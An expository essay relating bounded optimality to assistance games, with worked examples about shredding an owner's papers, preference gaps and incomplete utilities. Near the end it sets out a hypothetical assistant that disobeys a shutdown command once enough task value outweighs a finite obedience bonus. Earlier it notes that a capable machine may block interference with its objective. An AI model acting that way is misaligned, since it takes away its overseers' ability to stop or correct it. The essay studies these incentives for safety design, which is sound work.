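# Bounded optimality when the designer cannot write down the objective

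## Bounded optimality and assistance games

A computer system meets the standard of bounded optimality if, of all the programs its hardware can run, it runs the one that scores highest on a performance measure the designer supplies. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop both, roughly twenty years apart. The two are hard to combine. Bounded optimality presupposes that somebody has written down the performance measure, but assistance games exist because nobody knows how to write one for human welfare.

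### Four notions of rationality

Artificial intelligence researchers call anything that perceives and acts an agent, and they have long wanted a definition of rational action for agents. Such a definition is of little use to an engineer unless some program can satisfy it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compared four candidate definitions and found only bounded optimality satisfactory.

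Perfect rationality is the classical notion of rationality in economics and philosophy. A perfectly rational agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived so far, where expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But working out this action takes time. Suppose a personal computer plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. A perfectly rational player would always make the move that maximises its expected points, and Russell and Subramanian claim that no possible program plays this way. A program could find the best move in each position by searching the game to its end, but it would run out of time and lose.

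The same search program is calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Such programs exist, and Russell and Subramanian describe calculative rationality as the notion that AI research had actually studied. But in a game like chess, no program can return that choice in time to use it, and the right move may arrive 10⁵⁰ times too late. The usual response was to build a calculatively rational program first and then speed it up. Russell and Subramanian suspected that this was a poor place to start, though they said they had not proved it.

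The statistician I. J. Good described metalevel rationality in 1971 as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. For each decision, a metalevel rational agent carries out the best possible combination of computations and action. In chess, the computations are expansions of positions in the tree of possible continuations, and the agent would carry out whichever set of expansions leads to the best move among all the sets that finish within the time limit. But choosing those expansions is also a computation, often a harder one than the chess problem. Rough approximations work well in practice, such as limiting how far a chess program looks ahead, but the full standard is again unattainable.

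Russell and Subramanian attribute the problem to what these definitions optimise. Perfect and calculative rationality set a standard for actions, and metalevel rationality sets one for deliberations, but a designer directly controls only the program. Bounded optimality therefore requires the best program. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) argues that there is no sensible notion of the rational action for a bounded system, because the system would have to know what to do when it cannot calculate what to do. One can only ask which configuration does best on average over the decisions it will face.

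### The formal definition

The architecture, M, is a fixed machine that runs a program for one time step after another. Only finitely many programs fit on it, and l stands for any one of them. The environment, E, consists of a set of states, a rule for how the agent's actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives. When M runs l in E, a complete history of states results. The performance measure, or utility function, U gives every such history a number that says how good it is. The value of a program is then

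V(l, M, E) = U(the history that l produces when M runs it in E),

and the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E) among all programs that M can run.

If the designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, V becomes an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities.

These formulas need no separate penalty for slow thinking, because the world keeps moving while the machine computes. A chess program that deliberates too long loses on time, and U scores the resulting history as a loss. A best program must also exist, because the number of possible programs is finite. A computer with eight megabytes of memory holds about 67 million bits, which allows 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. A much smaller number of these play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament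 conditions, though Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not say which.

"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" identifies the best program for some simple environments. Its main example is a mail sorter, a machine that reads the address on each letter and must route the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its program is built from ready-made decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. In a numerical example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known, the bounded-optimal program is the single best procedure that finishes in time, which is the five-second procedure for a deadline of six seconds and the seven-second procedure for a deadline of eight. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, it is optimal to run the two-second procedure, then the five-second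 one, and to act on the better finished answer when time runs out. The deadline falls between the second and the seventh second with probability 0.5, and after the seventh with probability 0.3, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline mainly as a property of the utility function rather than the environment, because it specifies how much an action is worth at different times. In the example, only U changes, while the machine and the three procedures stay the same, and the best program changes with U. A bounded-optimal program is therefore optimal relative to a particular U and a particular machine.

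### The designer's part

Russell and Subramanian describe U as "external to the agent and its environment", since it defines the problem that the designer has to solve. They add that an agent may contain an explicit representation of U but need not. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, uses the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers know that its owner wants a clean floor, but the Roomba has no representation of that aim. It simply executes a procedure that its designers expect to work most of the time. The procedure fails if, for example, a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, because the Roomba then spreads the mess through the living room. One can still ask whether the Roomba runs the best program for its hardware, because the program is judged by the state of the floor and the designers' standard for it.

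So the designer needs the utility function U even though the agent does not. In Russell and Subramanian's recipe for constructing a provably bounded-optimal agent, the designer first specifies the environment and U. The designer then specifies a class of machines, proposes a construction method, and proves that the method yields bounded-optimal agents. That proof cannot be given without U. The same is true for their looser, asymptotic definition, which allows a program to need a machine faster by some constant factor.

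Machine learning does not remove the requirement either, at least in the form they studied. They show that a learning algorithm can find good decision procedures from experience. With high probability, the resulting program falls short of the best one by no more than the error in the learned procedures plus twice the error in the estimates of their quality. But the algorithm learns from training episodes labeled with the utility each one earned, so somebody must already be able to score a history once it has happened. This is easy enough when the task is sorting mail, but it is much of the problem when the objective is human welfare.

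### Why Russell gave up the fixed objective

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "standard model" to mean the approach in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. He now regards it as a mistake, despite its successes. He argues that people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly outside laboratories and artificial settings such as a Go board. A highly capable machine will pursue the stated objective anyway and may take steps to stop anyone from interfering. Defining intelligence as success in achieving one's own objectives is reasonable for humans, but Russell thinks it was an error to apply that definition to machines, whose purpose is to achieve human objectives.

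Bounded optimality does not protect a machine's owner if the performance measure is wrong. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. A bounded-optimal program for this U does the same as far as its hardware allows, and better hardware only leads to more dumping.

Many of Russell's illustrations are legends, King Midas among them, and what they support is a judgement of likelihood. They do not show that a correct objective is impossible to write in every domain. Russell accepts this and treats the standard model as an extreme special case, suitable wherever people can specify everything relevant within the machine's scope of action. Chess qualifies, and so does mail sorting. For the remaining cases he set out three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

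1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Preferences here are about how the entire future goes, including gambles between possible futures. Russell also uses "behaviour" broadly, counting as evidence commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even the artefacts and social structures that people have built.

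### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and three Berkeley co-authors, Russell among them, turned this programme into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between two players, whom they call the human and the robot. These are the person and the assistant in the terms used here, and the game now usually goes by the name of assistance game. It has the following parts:

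- a set of world states, s;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible values of the objective parameter θ, whose true value only the person observes;
- a reward function R, which takes the state, both actions and θ and returns a number;
- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ and which both players know;
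- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. At each step, both players see the current state, act, receive the same reward R, and see each other's action. The person's policy may depend on θ and the history so far, while the assistant's may depend only on the history. An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, but finding such a pair is hard.

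The model depends on both players receiving the same reward. Because the person gains when the assistant understands θ better, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either. The assistant need not acquire the person's tastes. If it watches someone's morning routine and concludes that coffee matters a great deal to them, it should help provide coffee without wanting to drink any. Its aim of maximising the person's reward is fixed from the start, and it learns what that aim requires by observing the person.

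Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any mix. The assistant can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If every value of θ is equally likely beforehand, an assistant that ignores the person's move must rely on the average, θ = 0.5. It makes 50 of each, because that option is worth 50, while 90 items of one kind are worth 45 in expectation.

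Now suppose that the assistant takes the person's move into account, and that the person makes whatever they value most. If the person makes two paperclips, the assistant can infer that θ is above one half. Its average for θ rises to 0.75, so ninety paperclips are worth 67.5 in expectation, while fifty of each are still worth 50. By symmetry, if the person makes two staples, ninety staples are worth 67.5. Taking the person's single action into account therefore raises the expected reward of the assistant's own move from 50 to 67.5.

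The example also shows that uncertainty about an objective matters when the machine can learn more about it. Russell concedes that if nothing can resolve the uncertainty, the designer can average over the possible objectives and give the machine the result. If further evidence is available, the averaged problem is no longer equivalent to the original one, and a machine that solves it makes fifty of each whatever the person does. Russell sees the information about preferences that reaches the machine while it is running as the main difference between his model and the standard model. Other results also depend on this information, including the finding that an uncertain assistant can have a reason to let the person switch it off.

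Recent papers still use the definition, with variations. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, so the assistant sees the person's action before choosing its own. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the person may have a different θ in every round. In both versions, θ is hidden from the assistant.

### Limited machines and limited people

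An assistant in an assistance game is still a program on a finite machine, and Russell's group planned early on to study it as one. The Future of Life Institute recommended $342,727 for a project of his on value alignment, the problem of giving machines objectives that agree with human ones. Kumar's September 2016 description of the project for the institute and the institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* both include the technical abstract, which was written before there were results to report. The core of the proposed approach was a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. The project would also draw on bounded optimality and rational metareasoning, the reasoned choice of which computations to perform, to study computational limits in humans and machines.

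Like the mail sorter, an assistant has limited computation and must weigh further deliberation against the need to act. People's computation is also limited, which distorts the evidence their behaviour gives about what they want. The project summary points out that people have not yet cured cancer, and that a machine should not infer from this that they do not care about curing it. Russell later made the same point with chess. The loser of a game made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that assumes perfect rationality might well conclude that the loser wanted to lose. To interpret a person's behaviour correctly, an assistant needs some account of how people with limited brains decide what to do.

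Bounded optimality thus seems to suit both players of an assistance game, but it still requires a U, and the designer of an assistant does not have one in the 1995 sense. The designer can write down a family of reward functions, one for each value of θ, and a prior over them. However, only the person observes θ, so neither the designer nor the assistant knows which reward function is the person's. If the best program is the one that scores highest on U, and U depends on θ, it is unclear what score should rank the programs that the assistant's machine can run.

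## What "optimal" means when the objective is unknown

### The combined definition

The 1995 definition needs two changes before it fits an assistant. A family of functions U_θ takes the place of the single performance measure U, with one function for each possible value of the objective parameter. The person also becomes part of the environment, since to the assistant the person is one more thing in the world that it perceives and that reacts to what it does. Let H be the person's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action the person might take, depending on θ and on the history so far. The score of a program is then

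V(l, M, E, H, θ) = the average of U_θ(h) over the histories h that can result when M runs l in E with a person who follows H and whose objective is θ.

The parameter θ enters this formula twice. It determines how good each history is, and it also affects which history occurs, because someone who wants paperclips acts differently from someone who wants staples. The program never observes θ, so its only evidence about θ is the person's behaviour.

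For any single θ there is still a best program, because M can run only finitely many, but it may be crude. If the person in the office-supplies game cares almost only about paperclips, no program does better than one that makes ninety paperclips without looking at what the person does. The same program is nearly worthless to someone who wants staples. Each program therefore has a list of scores, one for each θ, and the designer needs a rule for comparing these lists before calling any program optimal.

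### Three standards

Suppose an assistant has to deal with the old papers in an office while their owner is away. Under objective θ1 the owner wants the space, and under objective θ2 the owner wants the papers. The assistant can run three programs. Program a shreds everything, program b packs everything into boxes, and program c scans what it can and shreds the rest. The designer thinks θ1 has probability 0.9. The scores are invented.

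| Program | Score under θ1 | Score under θ2 | Expected score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (shred) | 10 | −10 | 8 | −10 | 20 |
| b (box) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| c (scan) | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 | 5 |

Under the true θ, the best program is a if the owner wants the space and b if the owner wants the papers, regardless of what anyone believed beforehand. This is the standard that matters to the owner, but a designer cannot use it to choose a program because only the owner observes θ. Researchers can use it when they set θ themselves. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft. They sampled each goal house from a dataset and hid it from the assistant. Because they knew the goal, they could score every block the assistant placed as right or wrong.

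A designer who has a prior can rank programs by expected score, which is the average of a program's scores weighted by the probability of each θ. Program a then has the highest expected score, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If θ2 turns out to be true, a scores 20 points less than b, but a was still the right choice by this standard. The prior need not be exact, because a has the highest expected score whenever the probability of θ1 is above about 0.79. Program c has the highest between about 0.45 and 0.79, and b has the highest below that.

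It is less clear whose prior this should be. In the assistance game, both players know the distribution θ is drawn from, but outside the model nobody draws a person's objective from a known distribution. The program has no prior until the designer supplies one, so in practice the prior is the designer's. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the 2016 paper on assistance games, suggested that a company with many users could fit the prior to data about them. Then 0.9 would mean that nine owners in ten want the space, and program a would serve the customers best on average but destroy the tenth owner's papers. For a single owner, 0.9 can only express how confident the designer is. Hadfield-Menell also said that work on assistance games still lacked a rigorous account of where priors should come from.

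A prior can also exclude the true hypothesis. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hadfield-Menell, pointed out that Bayesian inference cannot recover from this, though it can recover from a probability that is wrong by a factor of two. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a social network that measures how much people engage with it but not how much they regret doing so. If every θ in the designer's family describes only engagement, no amount of observation will lead the assistant to the right θ.

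Worst-case standards don't require probabilities. A designer can choose the program with the highest worst-case score or the one with the smallest worst-case regret. A program's regret for a given θ is the best program's score minus its own. Both standards select c, which isn't the best program for either θ but scores close to the best for both. Hadfield-Menell recommends using the broadest available set of possible objectives for this kind of analysis.

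A broad set has a drawback, however. Suppose the designer adds an objective θ3, under which the owner considers scanning a breach of confidence, so that c scores −20 and the other two programs score 0. Program b now wins on both worst-case standards, however unlikely θ3 is. If θ3 had a probability of one in a million, adding it would hardly change the expected scores. With a worst-case standard, the designer doesn't have to decide how probable each objective is, but does have to decide which objectives to include, and that decision can matter just as much.

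Another difficulty with both expected scores and worst-case scores is that they compare numbers across different θs. In utility theory, a person's utility function has no fixed zero point or unit. If the designer multiplies all the scores under θ2 by ten, an owner with that objective still prefers b to c and c to a, and by the same proportions. But the expected scores become −1 for a, 10 for b and 10.4 for c, so c replaces a as the winner. Option c still has the best worst-case score, while b now has the smallest worst-case regret. A block is a natural unit in the Minecraft game, but human welfare has no obvious equivalent, so a designer who writes down U_θ also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much weight each possible objective gets relative to the others.

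Of the three standards, the expected score is the closest to what Russell and Subramanian proposed. If θ counts as a hidden feature of the environment, their average over possible environments covers an unknown objective too. The bounded-optimal assistant then runs

l_opt = the program l that maximises the sum, over all θ, of P(θ) × V(l, M, E, H, θ), among all programs that M can run,

where P is the designer's prior. This assumes that the person has one θ to begin with, which is open to doubt.

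### When uncertainty about the objective matters

Suppose that no evidence about θ can arrive, for example because the owner stays away until the papers are dealt with. A program then produces the same histories with the same probabilities whatever θ is. If P_l(h) is the probability that program l produces history h, its expected score is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_h P_l(h) U_θ(h) = Σ_h P_l(h) Ū(h), where Ū(h) = Σ_θ P(θ) U_θ(h).

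The right-hand side only reorders the sums. But Ū, the average of the performance measures, does not contain θ, and the designer can write it down in advance. This is why, as Russell conceded, an assistant that can learn nothing more may act on the average reward. The argument holds for slow machines as well as fast ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the last phase of an apprenticeship, when the assistant has stopped observing the person and works alone. The assistant should then average over its posterior. In the office-supplies game, it can use the average θ because the reward is linear in θ. When the reward is not linear in θ, the assistant has to average the reward functions themselves.

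The calculation changes if the owner comes back while the papers are still there. The designer can then consider a program d, which waits, watches the owner, and then shreds or boxes the papers accordingly. If watching reveals θ and the delay lowers the score by one point, program d scores 9 under either θ. Its expected score of 9 beats the 8 of program a, its worst score is 9, and its worst regret is 1, so d is now the best program by every standard the designer can apply.

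A machine that maximises Ū would not run d. By that measure shredding is worth 8 and boxing is worth 1, regardless of how the owner behaves. Program d shreds nine times in ten, boxes once in ten and pays a point for the delay, which gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 − 1 = 6.3. The error is to keep using the prior after the owner's behaviour has shown which θ is true. The correct value of a history is its average under the posterior that this history supports:

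W(h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) U_θ(h).

A program gets information about θ only through the history, so its actions provide no further evidence, and P(θ | h) is the same whichever program produced h. W is therefore the same function of histories for every program, and a program's expected score is the average of W over the histories it produces. The 1995 definition applies again, with W in place of U.

So a designer can write down a performance measure, W, without knowing what the person wants. But W depends on both P and H, because the posterior depends on how likely each kind of person was to behave as this one did. An error in either makes W wrong, and a program can be bounded-optimal for the wrong W just as easily as for the wrong U.

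### A best response or an optimal pair

The calculations so far assume a fixed H. A program that scores highest against that H is a best response to that person. Laidlaw and colleagues point out, following earlier work by Shah and others, that finding a best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which a single agent cannot see the full state and acts on its beliefs about it. Even a fixed H can depend on the whole history, so it can describe someone who gradually learns how the assistant reacts.

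An optimal pair is a more ambitious target because it is the best combination of one policy for the person and one for the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person observes θ.

The office-supplies game shows the difference. A person who makes whatever they value most will make one paperclip and one staple only if θ is one half. In the optimal pair of policies, the person does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1. But after seeing two staples, the assistant would make ninety more, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it would make fifty of each, worth 50, so the person gains 4.1 from the assistant's production by giving up 0.02 of their own.

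Averaged over all θ, this raises the joint reward from 69 to about 69.27. The assistant follows the same policy in both cases. It makes ninety of an item if the person made two of it, and fifty of each if the person made one of each. The improvement comes entirely from the person, so no change to the assistant's program could have produced it.

The person's behavior can matter much more than this. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports an experiment in which a simulated person steered a robot across a grid, and the robot inferred from the route which areas were valuable before continuing alone. Some simulated people took the most rewarding route. Others chose the route that would teach the robot's inference method the most, for instance by visiting several good areas instead of staying at the best one. The teaching routes reduced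 the robot's average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when rewards depended on three features of the map, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when they depended on ten. But the simulated teachers knew how the robot would interpret their routes, which ordinary users mostly do not.

Two players can each respond optimally to the other without being the optimal pair. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation proves this with a robot that watches a person in a practice area and must then decide, alone, whether to enter a region with lava. Half of the possible people like lava and half dislike it equally strongly. The person can't show this preference directly in the practice area, but can choose between two equally good routes. If the person picks a route at random and the robot ignores the choice, neither can gain by changing policy alone. They would do better with a code in which one route means "enter" and the other means "stay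 out". The reverse code would work equally well, but if the person uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot will always make the wrong choice.

Hadfield-Menell concludes that "we can not actually plan for H", meaning that a designer can at best influence the person indirectly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives guarantees on assistance regret, which compares the reward of both players with that of the best joint policy in hindsight. These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, and the designer can install only the assistant's. In every round, the person computes what a central planner would have both players do, given all the earlier values of θ, and then carries out the human half of the plan.

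The best response is therefore the realistic target for a designer who controls only the assistant. The designer can still reach the optimal pair if both players want the same thing and the person will learn how the program behaves and respond optimally to it. The designer would then choose the program that works best given that response, and could, for example, settle on one of the two lava codes and publish it. People do adapt to some extent, but this falls far short of an optimal response to a complicated program. Hadfield-Menell mentions users who avoid clicking on an item because a recommender system would then show them more of the same.

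Laidlaw and colleagues chose to train the assistant as a best response to a fixed model of the human player, which they built by imitation learning. They took the distribution over about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals from the dataset of houses. On houses not seen in training, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 per cent and reduced the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158. These figures come from tests with the same kind of simulated human that the assistant trained with. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with an assistant's help than without it.

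A best response to the wrong model of the person can be worse than no assistance. In another of Hadfield-Menell's simulations, a person repeatedly chooses among four options that each give one point or nothing, and can learn which option gives a point most often only by trying them. The assistant sees the person's choices but not the rewards, and can overrule the choices. When the person usually picked the option with the best record so far, an assistant trained on that behaviour raised the total reward by 2.13, while one trained on the assumption that the person already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. Across six models of the person, assistance reduced the reward in sixteen of the thirty pairings in which the assistant was trained on the wrong model.

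### Programs that work for any deadline

If P and H are so easy to get wrong, a program that did well without them would be valuable. Russell and Subramanian showed how to build such a program when one part of the performance measure is unknown, namely how the value of an action depends on time. Their program does well whatever that dependence is.

Russell and Subramanian's result uses a relaxed version of bounded optimality. Computer scientists regard a sorting method that takes n log n steps as an improvement on one that takes n², but they ignore constant factors, which depend on the machine. Similarly, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant k, it scores at least as well on a machine k times faster than M as any other program does on M. The worst-case version compares the lowest scores over all environments of a given complexity, and the condition has to hold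 only when that complexity is large enough. The average-case version compares expected scores. They speed up the machine instead of allowing more time because their programs control their own running time and trade it against quality.

A universal program is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every performance measure in a family whose members differ only in how they treat time. One measure might set a deadline of one minute, another might set a deadline at a random moment, and a third might subtract a fixed amount from the score for every second. To build it, the designer picks a very short time ε and finds a good program for each of the fixed deadlines ε, 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on. The universal program runs these one after another and keeps the best answer so far.

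The doubling limits the wasted time. Suppose the deadline turns out to be t. The first program designed for a deadline of t or later was designed for less than 2t. The programs before it take less time in total than it is allotted, so it finishes before 4t. On a machine four times faster, it finishes before t, with an answer at least as good as any the original machine could have produced by then. If the individual programs are only asymptotically bounded-optimal and need machines up to k times faster, the total factor is 4k.

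The mail sorter's three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With ε at one second, the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, so the universal program does nothing for the first, runs the two-second procedure for each of the next two, and runs the seven-second procedure for the last. On a machine four times faster, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine reaches 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven, so it is behind the universal program from half a second on. If both ran on the original machine, with a deadline equally likely to fall at any time in a ten-second period, the universal program would score 0.16 and the best program 0.25.

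The program also needs a rule for when to stop. If the deadline is announced by a signal, which Russell and Subramanian call a herald, the program can run until the signal comes. If there is only a penalty for time, the designer has to supply an aspiration level, which is the quality at which a program designed for that penalty would have stopped. So even a universal program needs some information about the measure used to judge it.

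### From deadlines to ends

Russell and Subramanian's construction requires every performance measure in the family to rank the possible actions in the same order. A late delivery to the right bin may be worth less than a prompt one, but the wrong bin never becomes the better choice. The office example violates this condition because the order is shred, scan, box under θ1 and the reverse under θ2.

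No program can be universal for both θ1 and θ2 when the owner is away and the same three outcomes are available. On some faster machine, a universal program would have to score at least 10 under θ1, because a does so on the original machine, and at least 10 under θ2, because b does. Only shredding achieves the first and only boxing achieves the second. Without evidence about θ, the program behaves the same way in both cases, so it must fail in at least one of them, however large k is.

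Running several candidates in turn does not help the assistant either. The sorter's procedures only recommend an action, so the machine can run several and keep the best recommendation, losing only time. It can compare the quality of two answers even when the deadline is unknown. The assistant could likewise prepare one plan for shredding and another for boxing, but it would need θ to decide which is better.

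The construction does carry over when an assistant knows how its user ranks the possible results and is unsure only how impatient the user is, because the possible objectives then form a family of the required kind. The herald is the user's interruption to ask for the best answer so far.

When objectives differ in other ways, one program can serve many of them if somebody tells it which one to pursue. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal goal-conditioned agent as a policy that maximises the probability of success for every goal in a given set. A weaker definition allows a limited failure rate relative to the optimal agent, for goals up to a certain depth. In both definitions the policy receives the goal as an input, whereas an assistant receives only the behaviour of someone who has the goal. On a small machine, even a program that receives θ may do worse than the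 best program for that particular θ, because a specialised program can use all the memory for one objective.

Program d comes closest to a universal program in the office example because it uses the owner's behaviour as evidence about θ. It still scores 9, while the best program for each θ scores 10. It loses the point because it has to wait for the owner to act, and a faster computer does not make the owner act sooner.

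## Whether people have an objective that can be learned

Program d, which watches the owner before it touches the papers, works well only if two assumptions hold: the owner has a single objective θ, and the owner's behaviour is good evidence of θ. Without a single objective, there is no function U_θ for the program to score well on. The combined definition builds the second assumption into H, the rule that connects what people want with what they do, and takes H as given. Critics have disputed both assumptions.

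### Welfare, preferences and reasons

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to get rid of all the old papers. The papers include the records of a pension the owner has forgotten and a receipt for a deposit the owner would rather not return to a former tenant. Shredding everything satisfies the owner's preference but harms the owner's welfare, because the pension will be harder to claim. There is also good reason to keep the receipt, whatever the owner wants, because the deposit belongs to the tenant. A designer could write a performance measure for the owner's preferences, for the owner's welfare or for what there is good reason to do, and the best program would depend on which one the designer chose.

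Russell's first principle is stated in terms of preferences, but the word is ambiguous. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference can be a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. An owner might keep papers out of habit, yet dislike having them around and think it best to scan them. Economists also disagree about whether utility is an amount of welfare that can be compared between people or only a record of how one person ranks the options.

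Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think preferences are the wrong standard. They welcome Russell's rejection of fixed objectives, but they argue that a machine that efficiently satisfies pointless human wishes is not really intelligent. They think a machine should assess for itself which ends are good. Russell recognises, as they acknowledge, that doing what people want is sometimes not especially good, but his machine still learns about ends only by finding out what people want.

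Bounded optimality is compatible with either view, because U can measure anything, but the choice of view affects what an assistant can learn. Behaviour is fairly direct evidence of what people are disposed to choose and weaker evidence of what benefits them. It is evidence of what there is good reason to do only insofar as people recognise good reasons and act on them. Wright and Sparks propose research directions, not a measure that could rank programs. They also call the role of uncertainty in Russell's account ad hoc, and expect a machine that reflects on reasons to have a better explanation for it. But such a machine would need some way to discover that it had misjudged the reasons, whereas in Russell's scheme the person corrects it.

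### Preferences with gaps

Even if preferences are the right standard, they may not fit into a single function. In utility theory, people whose preferences obey certain axioms behave as if they maximised the expected value of some utility function U. One axiom, completeness, requires a person to prefer one of any two options or find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher income abroad would decide the matter, and it may well not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments that found such gaps.

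The usual defence of completeness is that gaps in people's preferences make them exploitable. Suppose the owner has a cleared office and cannot rank it against a boxed archive. A trader offers the archive in exchange for the office, then offers a slightly smaller cleared office for the archive. The owner has no reason to refuse either trade, but is worse off after accepting both. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose argument Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt, points out that the owner can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option already turned down. Rational people can therefore have gaps in their preferences.

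A related objection is that a reward added up step by step cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise, because the value of the last step depends on what someone said long before. Russell's broad definition of preferences answers this objection because it covers how the entire future goes, which can include keeping the promise. But if a function gives every history a number, the definition leaves no room for pairs of histories that a person cannot rank, since any two numbers can be compared.

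A gap in the owner's preferences is different from uncertainty about θ, which the assistance game already handles. Uncertainty is about a fact that further evidence might reveal. If the owner has not decided how much space matters compared with records, there is no such fact for the assistant to discover, however long it watches.

### When no program is best

The office example can show what a gap does to the definition. Suppose the same owner values both space and records, and take the two columns of scores as scores on these two values. Shredding gets (10, −10), boxing (0, 10) and scanning (6, 5). One program beats another if it scores at least as high on both values and higher on one of them. None of the three beats any other. A fourth program, which leaves the boxes in the corridor, scores (−1, 9), so boxing beats it. The definition can rule out this fourth program but cannot choose among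 the rest. In place of a single bounded-optimal program there is

the unbeaten set = all programs M can run that no other program M can run beats.

This set always has at least one member, because M can run only finitely many programs.

A designer can still force a choice by giving each value a weight. The weights work as the prior probabilities did, so shredding is the better choice if space has more than about 0.79 of the weight. But the owner has no such weight, so the designer has decided for the owner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about this on a larger scale, with assistants that steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have formed a preference.

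Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, include incomplete preferences in an assistance game. It is a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. Here a person with private utilities sends the assistant a message made up of choices the person has made, and the assistant infers the utilities from them. The assistant then carries out a new action, keeps to the status quo or leaves the decision to the person. Its payoff is the person's utility.

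The person in this game may choose more than one of the options offered. In one example, the person has two hidden utilities. Between options worth (7.25, 1.79) and (9.47, 3.05), the person chooses only the second, which is better on both utilities. Between (9.1, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), the person chooses both, because each is better on one utility. From 100 choices by a simulated person, a statistical method recovered both utilities, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. A gap in people's preferences therefore need not prevent learning, provided that they can report it.

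Companies that train language models on human judgements usually ask people which of two answers is better and do not let them decline. Benavoli and colleagues model a person making such forced choices as weighting the two utilities, with a weight that varies a little between occasions. Suppose the owner gives space a weight of 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Scanning beats shredding at the average weight, but on more than a third of occasions the weight exceeds 0.79 and the owner chooses shredding. An assistant that assumes a single utility would conclude that the owner sometimes makes mistakes.

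This matters because, in Benavoli and colleagues' model, an assistant that has no uncertainty about the utilities never leaves a decision to a person who makes mistakes. If the person makes no mistakes and can report gaps, leaving the decision to them is at least as good as any other action. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of collecting preferences is flawed from the start. Their proof covers one mechanism for resolving forced choices, but they cite findings of similar effects with other mechanisms.

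### Values with strict priority

The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title depart from a single U in a different way. On an ordinary scale, enough small gains outweigh any large one. Suppose a designer wants an assistant to obey a shutdown command and gives obedience a bonus of 100. If each task the assistant could finish by disobeying is worth 30, it obeys when there are three such tasks, worth 90, but disobeys when there are four, worth 120. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks it takes for the assistant to disobey. With an infinite bonus, all obedient actions are worth infinity, so the assistant cannot choose the most helpful one.

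Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic utility, under which the assistant compares actions by obedience first and by task value only to break ties. An obedient action with a task value of 30 beats a disobedient one with a task value of 120, and it also beats an obedient one with a task value of 20. The priority depends on the current command, so the assistant has no reason to shut itself down when the person wants it to keep working.

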